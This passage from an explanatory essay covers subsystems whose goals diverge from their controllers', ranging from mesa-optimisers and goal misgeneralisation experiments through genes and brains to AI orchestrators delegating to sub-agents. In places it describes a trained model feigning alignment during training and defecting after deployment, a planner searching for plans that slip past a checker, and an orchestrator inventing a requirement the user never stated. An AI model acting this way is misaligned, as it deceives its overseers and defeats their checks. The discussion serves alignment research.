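These studies weaken the claim that specialists cannot see beyond their departments. They bear less on Selznick's loop, because a sales manager who understands the factory's problems may still argue for a larger sales budget. If the question is part of the difficulty, a controller can get a broader answer by asking a subsystem to name several problems instead of the most important one.

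### Objectives that a search produces

In machine learning, designers usually specify a subsystem's goal indirectly, by writing a score and using a training process to adjust a network until it does well on that score. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) considers what happens if the resulting network has an objective of its own.

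Hubinger and colleagues call a system an *optimiser* if it searches internally through possible actions or plans for ones that score well on an objective it represents explicitly. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but the optimiser was the person who designed it, because the cap does not search for anything. In machine learning, the training process is the *base optimiser*, and the score it uses is the *base objective*. If the network it produces is also an optimiser, they call it a *mesa-optimiser*, from a Greek word they translate as "below", and its objective the *mesa-objective*. They give humans as an example, since evolution selected people for reproductive success but people have many other aims.

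Suppose an agent learns to find the door in a series of mazes and receives a reward of 1 each time it reaches the door. Every door in training is red, so the goals "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward. If the agent then enters a maze with a blue door and a red box, it may walk straight to the box. It can still navigate the new maze, but it has learned to seek red things instead of doors. Hubinger and colleagues call such a system *pseudo-aligned*.

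The reward in this example correctly describes what the designers want, so they have solved the *outer alignment* problem of choosing a good base objective, but not the *inner alignment* problem of getting the network to adopt it. A rover that drives in circles because it earns a point per metre has an outer alignment problem instead, since it has learned exactly what its designers rewarded.

Demski and Garrabrant expect that mesa-optimisers, which are trained networks that run their own search, will often have objectives that differ from the one they were trained on. Repeating the training process's whole search inside the network would gain nothing, so the network has to make the problem easier. Its objective will therefore tend to be a useful rule of thumb, such as heading for red things. Training can only select for rules that work in the cases it includes.

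A mesa-optimiser is the whole trained network, and Hubinger and colleagues warn against imagining a small agent inside it. They describe their analysis as speculative and are unsure whether internal search is necessary or sufficient for a system to pursue a coherent objective. An agent might reach a red box out of a habit of heading for red things, without any search. Researchers also understand very little about when training produces optimisers.

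### Why testing cannot rule out the worst case

More testing can correct only the differences that the designers think to test for and that show up in the test. For example, they could put the agent in mazes with blue doors and retrain it if it went to the wrong place.

Demski and Garrabrant consider a mesa-optimiser that understands it is in training. It might do well on the base objective only so that the designers keep it, while watching for signs that training has ended. It would then fail after deployment, perhaps when it could do the most damage.

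A simple example shows why a record of good behaviour can never prove that a program is safe. Suppose a program should only ever print 1, and a single 0 would be a catastrophe. Some programs print 1 for a very long time and then print 0. Of all the programs of length *L* that ever print 0, one takes the longest to do so. A tester who cannot understand the code can be certain about a program of length *L* only by waiting longer than that.

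That delay is a version of the *Busy Beaver* function, which grows faster than any function a computer can calculate. A better-known version counts how many steps very simple computers, called Turing machines, can run before stopping. With two symbols and five internal states, the longest run is 47,176,870 steps. With six states, some machines run for more steps before stopping than a tower of fifteen tens, each the exponent of the one below.

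Averaging over all programs of length *L* does not help much. There are exponentially many of them, but the longest delay divided by an exponential still grows faster than any computable function. Requiring programs to be fast does not help either, because a slightly longer program can extend its wait.

Engineers rarely ask for this kind of certainty. If a system passes 3,000 independent tests without a failure, they can be 95% confident that it fails less than about once in 1,000 cases, provided that later cases resemble the tests. That guarantee is useful for most components, but it would not apply to a system that could distinguish tests from real use and behaved differently in each. Examining how a network reaches its decisions gives engineers evidence that testing alone cannot provide.

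### Experiments on learned goals

Researchers have seen agents competently pursue the wrong goal in many small experiments, and call this *goal misgeneralisation*. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes several early cases. In the video game CoinRun, the coin was always at the right end of the level during training, and agents learned to go right instead of looking for the coin. Agents trained in mazes where the cheese was always in the upper right corner later went to that corner and ignored cheese elsewhere.

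In another experiment, agents used keys to open chests. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. When the researchers reversed the proportions, the agents collected all the keys, although they needed only half of them. The agents had come to pursue keys for their own sake, much as a department may come to pursue its own part of an organisation's work.

An agent that fails at its true goal might be confused, so researchers need to check whether it is still competent. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) scored agents on both the true goal and a proxy goal in levels where the two led to different places. Agents that did badly on the true goal often did well on the proxy, even though the researchers had never used the proxy to train them. The same agents performed well in levels where the two goals agreed.

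The proposed remedy is to train agents on the levels where they fall furthest short of the best possible score. If the two goals differ in only one level in 10,000, an agent that always follows the proxy loses almost nothing on average, so ordinary training does little to correct it. Training on the largest shortfalls will concentrate on such levels, but only if the range of training levels includes them.

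#### Goals that persist after retraining

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied how an agent's whole training history affects its goals. They placed agents in 8-by-8 mazes containing an object of a particular shape and colour, such as a red cross. An agent received a reward of 1 for reaching the object and a penalty of 0.1 for every other step. Twelve agents trained on one object each, and another 96 trained on one object and then a second.

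Brown and Young then put each agent in mazes containing two objects, using 276 pairs and 100 trials per pair. Many of the objects had colours or shapes that the agent had never encountered. The reward did not favour one unfamiliar object over another, so the agents might have chosen erratically.

Their choices were fairly consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent and modelled the chance that the agent would choose object A over object B as

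1/(1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

For example, if A scores one point more than B, and B one point more than C, an agent should choose A over B 73% of the time, B over C 73% of the time, and A over C 88% of the time. Brown and Young fitted the scores to three quarters of the data. The scores then correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often in about 90% of the remaining pairs, compared with about half for guessing.

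Shape usually affected the agent's preferences more than colour. The agent also kept the preferences it learned in the first stage of training through the second, even when the second object shared neither colour nor shape with the first. If the two objects shared a feature, the agent came to value that feature more and learned less about the new feature. Reversing the order of training could therefore produce an agent with quite different preferences.

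A controller that retrains a subsystem for a new goal thus cannot assume that the old goal is gone. The effects of retraining were partly predictable, however. Brown and Young built a simple model that represents an agent's preferences with a few numbers and simulates how training changes them. It predicted preferences well, even for types of training history that were not used to fit it. They describe their setting as a deliberately controlled toy, and their agents are far simpler than a language model.

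*Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) suggests how old behaviour might survive training in language models. If a model contains several ways of behaving, each suited to certain conditions, training may change which one it uses without changing any of them.

In a simplified version, a model starts out equally likely to act carefully or recklessly, and training raises the odds of careful behaviour to 99 to 1. Later the model receives an unusual request that, under its original habits, favours reckless behaviour by 1,000 to 1. The combined odds are about 10 to 1 in favour of recklessness, so the model acts recklessly about 91% of the time. The demonstrations in the 2026 study, which are also deliberately artificial, show that training can succeed in this misleading way, but not how often it does in the models people use.

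These experiments are good evidence that learned goals can differ from the reward that produced them. None of them shows that an agent searched for ways to achieve a mesa-objective, and none involves an agent that behaved well to avoid correction.

### When one part can outwit another

Even parts with well-chosen goals can come into conflict if one becomes much more capable than the other. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent in which one part forms accurate beliefs about the world and another uses those beliefs to judge how well its plans are working. If the planning part becomes much more capable, it may find that the easiest way to get good results is to deceive the part that forms the beliefs. They say this design is not particularly realistic, but an AI system that proposes plans to a separate checker has a similar structure.

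Suppose the checker wrongly approves one in every 1,000 bad plans, and its errors are independent. A planner that tries 10 bad plans has about a 1% chance of finding one that passes. With 1,000 attempts the chance is 63%, and with 10,000 the planner is nearly certain to find one. The chance rises because the planner can search through more plans, while the checker's error rate stays the same.

Demski and Garrabrant therefore want designs to have *robustness to relative scale*, meaning their safety does not depend on the parts having similar abilities. An agent should not rely on outwitting its own parts unless its designers have a strong reason to think it always can. The checker might instead limit the number of attempts, or approve only plans it can verify step by step.

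Too large a gap can also stop a system from working, even without deception. In a *generative adversarial network*, one network makes fake images and another tries to tell them from real ones. In the original version, the first network's training signal is proportional to the probability the second assigns to a fake being real. If the second network improves until that probability falls from 50% to 0.1%, the signal becomes 500 times weaker, and the first network has almost nothing to learn from.

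### Proposed remedies

A controller can include a task's purpose in the delegated goal. A rover told to "drive to this waypoint to photograph the outcrop" has a reason to stop if a landslide buries the outcrop, but a rover told only to "drive to this waypoint" does not. Military orders that state the commander's intent work similarly and have the same weakness: the recipient has to understand the purpose well enough to apply it. Demski and Garrabrant think subgoals an agent sets deliberately may not be very hard to align if its designers already know how to delegate goals robustly. They see more difficulty in subsystems that nobody explicitly designed.

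Another remedy is to build parts that do not pursue goals at all. The house-building agent could use a program to list possible staircases, and the agent could then choose one. This works well for programs that people understand. But Demski and Garrabrant argue that if the program finds its answers through a powerful enough search, the search may produce an agent anyway, because agents are good at solving problems.

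In *Hierarchical Agency*, Jan Kulveit argues that researchers lack the mathematics to describe agents made of other agents, such as a company made of departments. He counts a group as an agent if treating it as having beliefs and goals helps predict its behaviour. By this test, a company is usually an agent, but a crowd in a shopping centre probably is not.

Kulveit wants a theory that describes the whole and its parts as the same kind of mathematical object. It should represent goals and beliefs, and describe real conflicts, including cases in which the whole gains power at the expense of its parts. A theory in which agents vote and produce a contract would not qualify, because a contract is not an agent. He thinks Garrabrant's Cartesian frames, a mathematical account of agents and their choices, describe actions better than they describe goals. He is more hopeful about active inference,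 a neuroscience theory that describes both perception and action in terms of beliefs.

Kulveit's model for this project is game theory. People knew much about conflict and cooperation from war, gambling and board games before mathematicians found a common structure in them. He hopes for a similar advance that could show, for example, when a company treats its departments fairly, or how an AI system should settle conflicts between its own aims.

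One reader asked whether the main question was still whether the top-level agent is aligned. Kulveit replied that the larger agent need not be the more powerful one. For example, a university's tea appreciation society has some goals of its own but is much weaker than its student members. The reader also pointed out that economists and psychologists understand complex systems by combining many partial tools, without one overall theory. Kulveit answered that a precise account of how values should change would hold up better as AI systems become more intelligent. This is a reason to look for such a theory, but none exists yet for designers to use.

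### Keeping a goal through long isolation

Some subsystems might have to keep a goal for decades or centuries without hearing from their controller. In *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that advanced AI could make this possible. Digital systems could store complex values, correct small errors in them, and keep copies in many places in case a disaster destroyed some. Finnveden and colleagues conclude that an institution built this way could last until a worldwide catastrophe or intelligent action interrupted it.

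Keeping several copies of a goal can greatly reduce storage errors. Suppose a goal takes up a million bits, and each bit has a 1 in 1,000 chance of flipping in a year. A single copy would gain about 1,000 errors in the first year. With three copies, a machine can compare them once a year and restore each bit to the majority value, which leaves about three errors a year. With nine copies, an error would get through about once every 8 million years on average. These figures assume that the copies fail independently and that the machine doing the repairs keeps working.

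A subsystem can keep the exact text of its goal and still come to interpret it differently. Suppose the goal is "Protect the settlers" and the settlement later includes visitors, unborn children and digital copies of people. The subsystem has to decide whether "settlers" covers them, and its decision depends on concepts that may be stored outside the goal and may change as the subsystem learns. It is easiest to argue that a goal will be preserved if it is separate from the rest of the subsystem's processing, but in a trained neural network it may not be.

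Designers could store the interpreter as well, by keeping an unchanged copy of the whole system and restarting it to decide difficult cases. The copy would give the same answer to the same question every time. But it would have no information about events since its creation, so another system would have to describe the new situation and could influence the answer through what it included. The copy would also have to extend its goal to cases outside its training, as the agents in the mazes did with unfamiliar shapes.

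Error correction preserves a mistaken goal just as well as a correct one, and it doesn't update the goal when the controller's wishes change. In the model of outdated goals, a target with *s* = 1 has a mean squared error of 7 when updates come every ten days with a two-day delay. After thirty years without an update, the error is about 11,000, even if the subsystem has kept the last message perfectly.

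## Genes and brains as a case of delegation without a return channel

The biologist Richard Dawkins argued that every animal with a brain results from a similar isolation. In chapter 4 of *The Selfish Gene* (1976), he explained that genes influence much of what an animal does but act too slowly to control its behaviour from moment to moment. Genes work by controlling how cells make proteins, and building an embryo this way takes months. A mouse has a fraction of a second to escape an owl, but even if a cell in the adult mouse switched on a gene at once, it would usually need minutes to make the protein. Genes can therefore affect the escape only in advance, by helping to build a brain that reacts quickly.

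Genes vary, and those that helped to build fast, well-prepared brains left more copies than those that did not. Dawkins describes genes as if they planned and gave orders, but the argument does not depend on this description.

### The chess program and the message from Andromeda

Dawkins compares genes to a chess programmer, who takes no part in the game once it starts. The programmer cannot store a reply to every position, because there are far too many. Even the first two moves by each player can be played in nearly 200,000 ways. The programmer instead gives the program the rules and some general advice, such as keeping the king protected, and the program works out its own moves.

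His other comparison comes from *A for Andromeda*, a science-fiction story by Fred Hoyle and John Elliot. The Andromedans, a civilisation 200 light-years away, want to influence other worlds. A question from Earth would take 200 years to arrive and the answer another 200, so conversation is pointless. Instead, they broadcast one long message with instructions for building and programming a computer. People on Earth build it, and it comes close to ruling the world before the hero destroys it. The Andromedans have no control over its decisions and cannot know that it exists.

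A chess programmer knows the rules of the game exactly, but the Andromedans had to write a program for worlds they knew nothing about. Their computer therefore needed to learn much more from its surroundings than a chess program does. Dawkins thinks brains need to do so for the same reason.

Genes also have limited room for instructions. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, each one of four kinds, so it can hold at most about 6 billion bits. A human brain has roughly 100 trillion connections. That leaves about one bit for every 17,000 connections, even if the genome described nothing else. Most of the detail in an adult brain has to come from growth and learning.

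### From fixed rules to a list of rewards

A fixed rule works if the future resembles the past. In Dawkins's example, a polar bear's genes in effect predict that the cub will be born somewhere cold, and they give it a thick white coat. If the Arctic turned into a desert, the prediction would be wrong and the cub would die.

Where the future is harder to predict, genes can build an animal that learns. Dawkins imagines a program that lists some things as good, such as a sweet taste, orgasm and a smiling child, and others as bad, such as pain, nausea and an empty stomach. The animal repeats actions that led to good things and avoids actions that led to bad ones.

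Encoding rewards and penalties in genes takes fewer instructions than encoding a rule for every situation. Suppose an animal's territory contains 1,000 kinds of plant. Fixed rules would need an entry for each one and wouldn't cover a plant that arrived later. With a reward for sweetness and a penalty for nausea, the animal can learn which plants to eat, including new ones. But it has to try them, and some mistakes are fatal. Dawkins suggests that this danger is why some animals came to imagine the results of an action before trying it.

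The list still contains predictions, such as that sweet things will be good for the animal. This was usually true when sweetness meant ripe fruit. Dawkins points out that the list does not account for saccharine, which tastes sweet but provides no energy, or for a world with so much sugar that people harm themselves by eating it.

Saccharine and abundant sugar are different kinds of proxy failure. Saccharine provides sweetness without the calories it stood for, much as a rover might polish dull rocks if it earned points for bright ones. Abundant sugar is an extreme case that never arose while the taste for sugar was evolving. Suppose sugar benefits an animal up to 100 grams a day and harms it beyond that, but the animal can never find more than 30. A gene that made it stop at 100 would not affect its behaviour, so natural selection could not favour that gene. The animal's descendants would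 have no such limit when they began to refine sugar.

Better information does not remove the problem. A nutritionist who knows exactly what sugar does still enjoys the taste, so the brain's goals diverge from those of the genes.

Genes get a kind of feedback, but only over generations, as some variants leave more copies than others. Suppose a variant that weakens the taste for sugar makes up 1% of the copies of a gene and leaves 1% more copies per generation than its rival. It would take about 460 generations to make up half the copies, or 11,500 years at 25 years per generation. In the first 200 years, its share would rise only from 1% to about 1.08%.

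### The single instruction that no species has received

Dawkins describes brains as gradually taking over decisions that genes once settled in advance. He presents the logical end of this trend as a single instruction, "do whatever you think best to keep us alive", where "us" means the genes. An animal that followed it would enjoy sugar only as long as sugar helped its genes. He says no species has reached this point but does not explain in detail what has prevented it.

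Yudkowsky's essay *Thou Art Godshatter* offers an explanation. Natural selection favours *inclusive genetic fitness*, which roughly means success in passing on copies of one's genes through one's own children or relatives. Nobody had an explicit concept of it before the twentieth century. An animal that tried to maximise it without knowing about things like kinship and alliances would do very badly.

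Yudkowsky thinks that a creature with this single goal is possible in principle. It would not need a separate drive to eat, because it would know that starving animals have no children. But brains learned from rewards for millions of years before any could reason in this general way. When human ancestors began to reason about consequences, using reason to get the existing rewards required a much smaller change than replacing the whole system. Selection works by small changes to animals that already exist, so it could not stop and redesign the brain around the new ability, as a human engineer could have.

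A reward based on surviving descendants would be closer to what selection favours than sweetness is, but an animal could hardly learn from it within one lifetime. Grandchildren arrive decades after an action and depend on thousands of other events, whereas a sweet taste comes within a second of the bite that caused it. In the terms Wolpert and Tumer used for teams of machines, sweetness is very learnable but not factored, meaning that actions that increase it do not always serve the overall goal.

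### Short and long leashes

In *The Robot's Rebellion* (2004), the cognitive scientist Keith Stanovich considers the argument from the animal's point of view. He uses Dawkins's terms *replicator*, for something that passes on its structure by copying, such as a gene, and *vehicle*, for the body that carries it. He agrees that bodies exist because they helped genes to make copies, but denies that people therefore have to keep serving that purpose.

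Susan Blackmore's review of Keith Stanovich's *The Robot's Rebellion* explains his image of a leash, which comes from the biologist E. O. Wilson's claim that genes keep culture on one. A bacterium is on a short leash because its genes may specify exactly how it responds to each condition. Longer-lived and more complex animals are on a long leash, meaning they have general goals and can choose how to meet them. Stanovich compares a short leash to a driver in her car and a long one to a Mars explorer, which needs general goals and flexible intelligence because signals take a long time to reach it. Real Mars rovers have had much narrower goals than this comparison suggests.

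People have both kinds of control. Stanovich calls the short-leash kind *TASS*, for "the autonomous set of systems". It includes hunger, sexual response and many automatic ways of reasoning. The long-leash kind is slower, deliberate thought, which can override TASS.

Stanovich's main claim is that a long leash gives the vehicle interests of its own. An animal that has only precise instructions shaped by selection has little basis for wanting anything else. A worker honeybee usually dies when it stings a mammal to protect the hive, and nothing suggests that its death interrupts any other plans. A person with general goals, such as staying alive and being happy, can meet them in ways that do nothing for the genes.

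Freedom from direct control cannot fully explain why a subsystem's interests separate from its controller's. *Machine Intentions* describes sceptics who think that a Mars rover's actions merely extend its designer's agency, because the design completely determines the machine's purpose. A rover that drives to a waypoint during a radio blackout does seem to gain no interests of its own from the loss of contact. The sceptics' argument is less convincing for a system that learns, because its designers don't determine everything it will pursue. To develop separate interests, a subsystem probably needs enough freedom to pursue goals, such as those supplied by a list of rewards, that it can satisfy without satisfying the controller's.

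### Where genes and people agree and disagree

The table compares what happens to copies of a person's genes with what happens to the person's own aims.

| Action | Copies of the person's genes | The person's own aims |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pulling a hand out of a fire | Helps | Helps |
| Having sex with contraception | Usually reduces them | Helps |
| Eating sweets until they cause illness | No help, and may reduce them | Harms |
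| Dying to save three siblings | Helps | Depends on the person |

In most of daily life, what people want also helps spread their genes, since a healthy, well-fed person with friends is more likely to have surviving children. Prospect's *what drives the human* gives contraception as an example of conflict. Sex became pleasurable because the pleasure led to reproduction, and people now pursue the pleasure while preventing reproduction.

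Overeating sweets now serves neither people nor their genes, so it does not fit the picture of a struggle between the two. In *Keith Stanovich* (2007), a Point of Inquiry interview, Stanovich says that the goals our genes gave us were fixed by the environments in which humans evolved. Someone who resists a third chocolate bar is therefore overriding a proxy for what once helped genes. People also plan for the times when they will fail to resist. Stanovich's example is a dieter who empties the fridge to limit the choices of a later self who may have different preferences.

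A full sibling has a one-half chance of sharing any particular variant of a gene that a person carries. If all four people would otherwise have the same number of children, dying to save three siblings preserves an average of 1.5 copies of the variant and loses one. Selection would favour a variant that produced this sacrifice, though the person might have good reasons to refuse. Dying to save one sibling preserves an average of only half a copy, so selection would not favour it, but someone might still do it for a brother they love. A person's own aims are therefore sometimes less selfish than those that would serve their genes best.

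### Why side with the organism?

Stanovich wants people to put their own goals ahead of those of their genes. He also wants them to be wary of *memes*, ideas that spread from person to person, because an idea can spread without being true or doing its holder any good. Blackmore accepts most of this but asks why anyone should side with the vehicle (the person). Stanovich says the brain contains no inner self that is aware of everything and in charge, and Blackmore had ended her own book on memes by saying that there is no one to rebel. If there is no such self, she argues, a person could just as rationally side with the planet's ecosystem, with the long survival of human genes, or with great science and literature.

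The interviewer on Point of Inquiry raised a similar question in 2007, and Stanovich answered with an image from the philosopher Otto Neurath. Sailors who cannot bring their boat ashore can repair it at sea by standing on some planks while they replace others. The repair may fail, because the planks they stand on may be rotten. In the same way, people can use the desires and beliefs they trust most to judge the rest, and later judge those too. Stanovich also borrows the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's distinction between wanting something and wanting to want it, as when two addicts take the same drug but only one wishes to be free of the desire.

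This explains how someone could revise their goals without a neutral standpoint. It does not show that the revised goals will favour the vehicle, so Blackmore's question is still a good one. But some of the disagreement disappears if "the vehicle's interests" means whatever a person endorses after reflection, because someone who cares most about the ecosystem can then put it first without acting against those interests. Stanovich's argument requires only the weaker claim that an action's usefulness to genes is not, by itself, a reason for a person to do it.

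### The case for specialised mechanisms

Some evolutionary psychologists doubt that human reasoning is as free of the genes as Stanovich thinks. In *Unraveling the Enigma of Human Intelligence*, Leda Cosmides and John Tooby distinguish *dedicated intelligence*, which solves a particular set of problems, from *improvisational intelligence*, which can deal with new ones. They accept that humans have both, but argue that dedicated programs for tasks such as learning grammar, choosing mates and judging character produce a very large part of human thought and action.

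Other animals can also have sophisticated dedicated programs. Male mice often kill unrelated pups, which makes the mother fertile again sooner. A male's first mating starts a timer in his nervous system that counts off the days of a normal pregnancy, and he stops killing pups several days before his own could be born. He can therefore spare his own pups without knowing anything about fatherhood. A stickleback takes greater risks to defend its nest when there are more eggs in it.

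Cosmides and Tooby consider improvisational intelligence hard to evolve and to explain. They suggest it may have come from combining many specialised programs with a system that tracks where and when each piece of information applies. If they are right, a brain that genes control only loosely may consist largely of tightly controlled programs working together.

Specialised mechanisms can also look irrational when they are working well. DeKay, Haselton and Kirkpatrick argue in *Reversing figure and ground in the rationality debate* that selection shaped human reasoning to be adaptive, which is not the same as being logical. They appeal to *error management theory*, which concerns mistakes that do unequal amounts of harm. Suppose one rustle in 100 is a snake, a needless jump does 1 unit of harm and a bite does 1,000. An animal that always jumps is wrong 99% of the time but suffers about 1 unit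 of harm per rustle on average, compared with 10 for an animal that never jumps.

Stanovich does not deny that such biases once helped, but he objects to calling them rational for a person today, because selection favours what is best for genes and rationality concerns what is best for the person. His book compares modern society to a sodium vapour lamp. Human colour vision adjusts well to most natural light but fails under these yellow street lamps, and he thinks much of modern life affects reasoning in a similar way. Cosmides and Tooby (2021), in *Adaptationism*, reply that formal methods are useful for new problems such as those in science and markets, but that nothing justifies using modern goals to measure human rationality.

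Cosmides and Tooby explain why a mechanism exists, while Stanovich asks whether a person should trust it now, and answering one question does not settle the other. But they do disagree about how much of human thought is general and flexible. If human thought is less general and flexible than Stanovich supposes, people have less power to override their older rewards, but those rewards can still conflict with what people want.

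### Whether genes can have purposes

The philosopher Mary Midgley objected to the language Dawkins used when he called people robot vehicles, blindly programmed to preserve their genes. When she complained about loose metaphor, he replied that the description was literally true if certain key words were taken as biologists define them. Midgley answered in *Selfish Genes and Social Darwinism* (1983) that only conscious agents can literally program anything. In her view, Dawkins had defined "gene" and "selfish" but not the words that most needed defining, such as "machine", "vehicle" and "programmed".

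She also objected to treating genes as the starting point of the explanation. Genes are pieces of matter whose present form depends on past environments and on what earlier organisms did, so they are no more the origin of behaviour than anything else in the chain of causes. She feared that readers would conclude they were helpless and stop trying to change. If genes really had ultimate power, Dawkins's advice to resist them would be as futile as asking a chess machine to play a different game.

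Stanovich agrees that "interactor" is more accurate than "vehicle" because it does not suggest that organisms are passive. He keeps the provocative words because he wants the idea to disturb readers enough that they do something about it. This defends the words as a way to motivate people but does not answer Midgley's point about what is literally true.

The time-lag argument holds despite her criticism, because it works as a statement about which genes left more copies. The comparison with delegation is weaker, because a rover can fail to do what its engineers want, whereas natural selection has no goals for an organism to fail. A couple who decide to have no children are therefore not disobeying anyone. People can still judge behaviour by the number of gene copies it leaves, but they have chosen that measure themselves.

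### What natural selection can show about AI

Many writers on AI alignment, including Hubinger and colleagues, use human evolution as a warning. Selection favoured reproductive success for a very long time, yet it produced intelligent animals that care about music, friendship and sweets, and that invented contraception.

The example shows that a process can select strongly for one result and produce capable agents that pursue something else. A proxy can also fail because of the agent's own abilities. A polar bear's coat would become useless only if the climate changed, but humans themselves refined the sugar and made the saccharine that turned sweetness into a poor guide to nutrition. Testing a proxy in the environment where a subsystem learned will not show what happens once the subsystem can change that environment.

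No species has had Dawkins's single instruction, so human evolution cannot show how an agent with such a broad aim would behave. It does show how narrower rewards can substitute for a broad aim for a long time and then stop doing so.

Critics argue that natural selection is too different from AI development to support predictions. Selection cannot plan ahead, examine a brain to see what it is learning, or stop an animal halfway through its life to correct it. Engineers can do all of these things to some extent. Yudkowsky's explanation partly supports this objection, since he attributes the result mainly to the crudeness of evolution. But engineers who train a neural network do not write down its goals directly either, and they only partly understand what it has learned.

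The alignment researcher Quintin Pope made a more specific objection in 2023. He argued that training corresponds to a person's lifetime of learning, not to selection, which is more like engineers choosing a network's design and rewards. Selection adjusts genomes, which set up a brain's learning process and its rewards, and each brain then acquires its particular values during one lifetime. On this view, an ancient hunter who loved honey and a modern child who loves ice cream are the results of two training runs with different experiences, rather than trained systems that began to misbehave when their surroundings changed.

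If Pope is right, the child's love of ice cream is weak evidence about whether a network will adopt the goal it is trained on. The child received a reward for sweetness and learned to like sweet things, as one would expect. This looks more like an outer alignment problem, in which the reward itself was a poor proxy. The example would still be a useful warning to anyone choosing a reward, because a proxy can work for thousands of generations and fail soon after the agent gains a new ability.

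The comparison with a single lifetime also gives mixed evidence about how well rewards determine values. Most parents come to love their children, so rewards and experience can produce a particular value fairly reliably. Yet people do not always pursue what their brains reward. Many refuse a drug because they expect to enjoy it too much, and unwilling addicts want to lose a desire that the drug has strengthened. A designer who knew only which things the brain rewards could not have predicted all of this.

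Human evolution is also a single case, and nobody can rerun it to see how often the result would be similar. It is good evidence that this kind of divergence is possible, but it cannot be used to estimate how likely a particular AI system is to diverge. Experiments on trained networks are better for that because researchers can vary the rewards and repeat the training.

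## AI agents that assign tasks to other AI agents

Researchers can test delegation directly by having AI agents assign tasks to one another. An *AI agent* is a program, usually built around a language model, that repeatedly uses a tool such as a web search, reads the result and decides what to do next. Developers increasingly let one agent, the *orchestrator*, divide a large task among several others, called *sub-agents*.

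A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its *context window*, and it tends to reason worse as irrelevant text fills that window. Developers therefore deliberately limit what agents send each other, so that each agent sees only what it needs. The limit does not come from distance, since an orchestrator could send everything it has read to a sub-agent in a fraction of a second. Before the work begins, the orchestrator has to judge what each sub-agent will need.

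### What an orchestrator hands over

In *AOrchestra* (Ruan, Xu and colleagues, 2026), an orchestrator hands a task to a sub-agent by specifying four items. The instruction states the goal and what counts as success. The context is what the orchestrator selects from earlier work. The tools are the actions the sub-agent may take, so they determine how much discretion it has. The fourth item is the language model that will do the work, and choosing it for each task lets the orchestrator send easy parts to a cheaper model.

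The sub-agent starts with only these items and can't see the orchestrator's conversation. After at most 50 steps, it returns a short summary, any files it made and any error messages. The orchestrator in this design can only delegate or give a final answer, so everything it learns about the task after starting comes from these reports.

Ruan and colleagues tested how much context an orchestrator should pass to its sub-agents, using 50 questions from GAIA, a set of research tasks for AI assistants. The reported success rate was 86% when sub-agents received only the instruction, 84% with the orchestrator's whole history and 96% with a selection from that history. But the results for each difficulty level add up to 42, 42 and 46 correct answers, or 84%, 84% and 92%. The selection did best either way, but its lead of four or five questions over the second-best condition could be luck.

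### How a sub-agent loses the purpose of its task

*Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2026) includes a log in which an orchestrator leaves out something important. The task comes from GAIA2, a benchmark in which circumstances change while the agents work. A user asked for a calendar entry for an evening at a wine bar with a contact named Deniz, an email to Deniz confirming the reservation, and a notification once this was done. If Deniz confirmed within three minutes, the user also wanted a cab and a message to a group of colleagues. Otherwise the agents were to do nothing more.

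The orchestrator delegated only the first half of the task. It told a sub-agent to look up Deniz, create the calendar entry, send the email and report to the user, and it supplied the tools for those steps. It did not mention the cab, the group message or the three-minute limit, so the sub-agent could not know that the reply to the email would determine what happened next.

The sub-agent did its jobs correctly. Then an email arrived from someone else, Nalani, and the sub-agent could not tell whether the email was relevant. It paused and asked the orchestrator, which still had the full request. The orchestrator told it to ignore the email if it was unrelated, to watch for an answer from Deniz, and to arrange the cab and the group message if Deniz confirmed.

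This was a coordination loss, since nothing suggests the two agents had different aims, and one exchange supplied the missing instructions. But the exchange happened only because an unrelated email prompted the sub-agent to ask. If sub-agents could not ask questions, the orchestrator would have had to wait for the final report before assigning the rest, while the three minutes passed.

An orchestrator can also add requirements that the user never stated. One GAIA question in Ruan and colleagues' study asks how many of twelve zodiac figures in a museum exhibition have a hand visible. In its first hand-over, the orchestrator added a definition that excluded animal paws and hooves. Its fifth hand-over counted paws that were clearly acting as hands. By the seventh, the orchestrator had written that the question itself specified the narrower definition, and it sent a sub-agent to check the monkey,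 the dog and the pig for paws. The final answer, 11, was still correct.

### Letting sub-agents ask for a change

In most earlier systems, an orchestrator cannot change a sub-agent's task until the sub-agent finishes or hits an error. It then creates a new sub-agent, which starts without the old one's memory. Feng and colleagues' system, POrchestra, lets a sub-agent pause at any step and send a message with its progress, the change it requests, and evidence from its tools. The orchestrator can then revise the goal, context, tools, or step limit, and the same sub-agent continues.

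Feng and colleagues also work out how often waiting makes help arrive too late. Suppose a sub-agent works for at least *H* steps before it reports, a problem is equally likely to appear at any of them, and help is useful only within *δ* steps of the problem. The chance that an orchestrator that waits for the report can help in time is at most

*δ*/*H*

With *H* = 40 and *δ* = 5, it is at most 12.5%. A rover's engineers face the same difficulty when an event on Mars ends before their reply can arrive.

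A sub-agent that is allowed to ask for help still has to recognise that it is stuck. In another of the logs, a sub-agent had to find the 2020 population of Greenland as listed on Wikipedia on 1 January 2021. It used its tools for searching the web and reading current pages about 25 times before it asked for access to old versions of the page. The orchestrator then gave it a tool for running code and an example of how to query Wikipedia's page history. The sub-agent found the figure on its next step.

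Feng and colleagues compared POrchestra with seven other systems, using three language models to do the work. It beat the best alternative by 7 to 11 percentage points on GAIA2, 2 to 8 on GAIA, and 1 on a set of software repairs, so its advantage was large mainly where circumstances changed during the task. When the researchers randomly took tools away from sub-agents, POrchestra recovered in 92% of cases, after an average delay of 1.67 steps. Having the orchestrator check on sub-agents every few steps also sped up recovery, but it took more computation and could interrupt useful work.

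Each kind of revision helped. Success on GAIA2 fell by 10.2 points when the orchestrator could not revise the goal, 7.8 when it could not revise the context, 7.1 for the tools and 6.3 for the step limit. Of the three parts of the message, the evidence did the most harm when removed, probably because the orchestrator could no longer judge whether a request was justified. In one comparison on GAIA2, handling these messages made up 9% of POrchestra's running cost, but its total cost was still 40% lower than AOrchestra's because the agents wasted less work.

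An orchestrator can also learn from the requests how to write better hand-overs. Feng and colleagues had a language model judge whether each request came from a poor hand-over or a change in circumstances, and trained only on the first kind. Adding this training to ordinary training on successful runs raised a small orchestrator's success rate on GAIA2 from 46.1% to 49.2%.

### When delegation beats working alone

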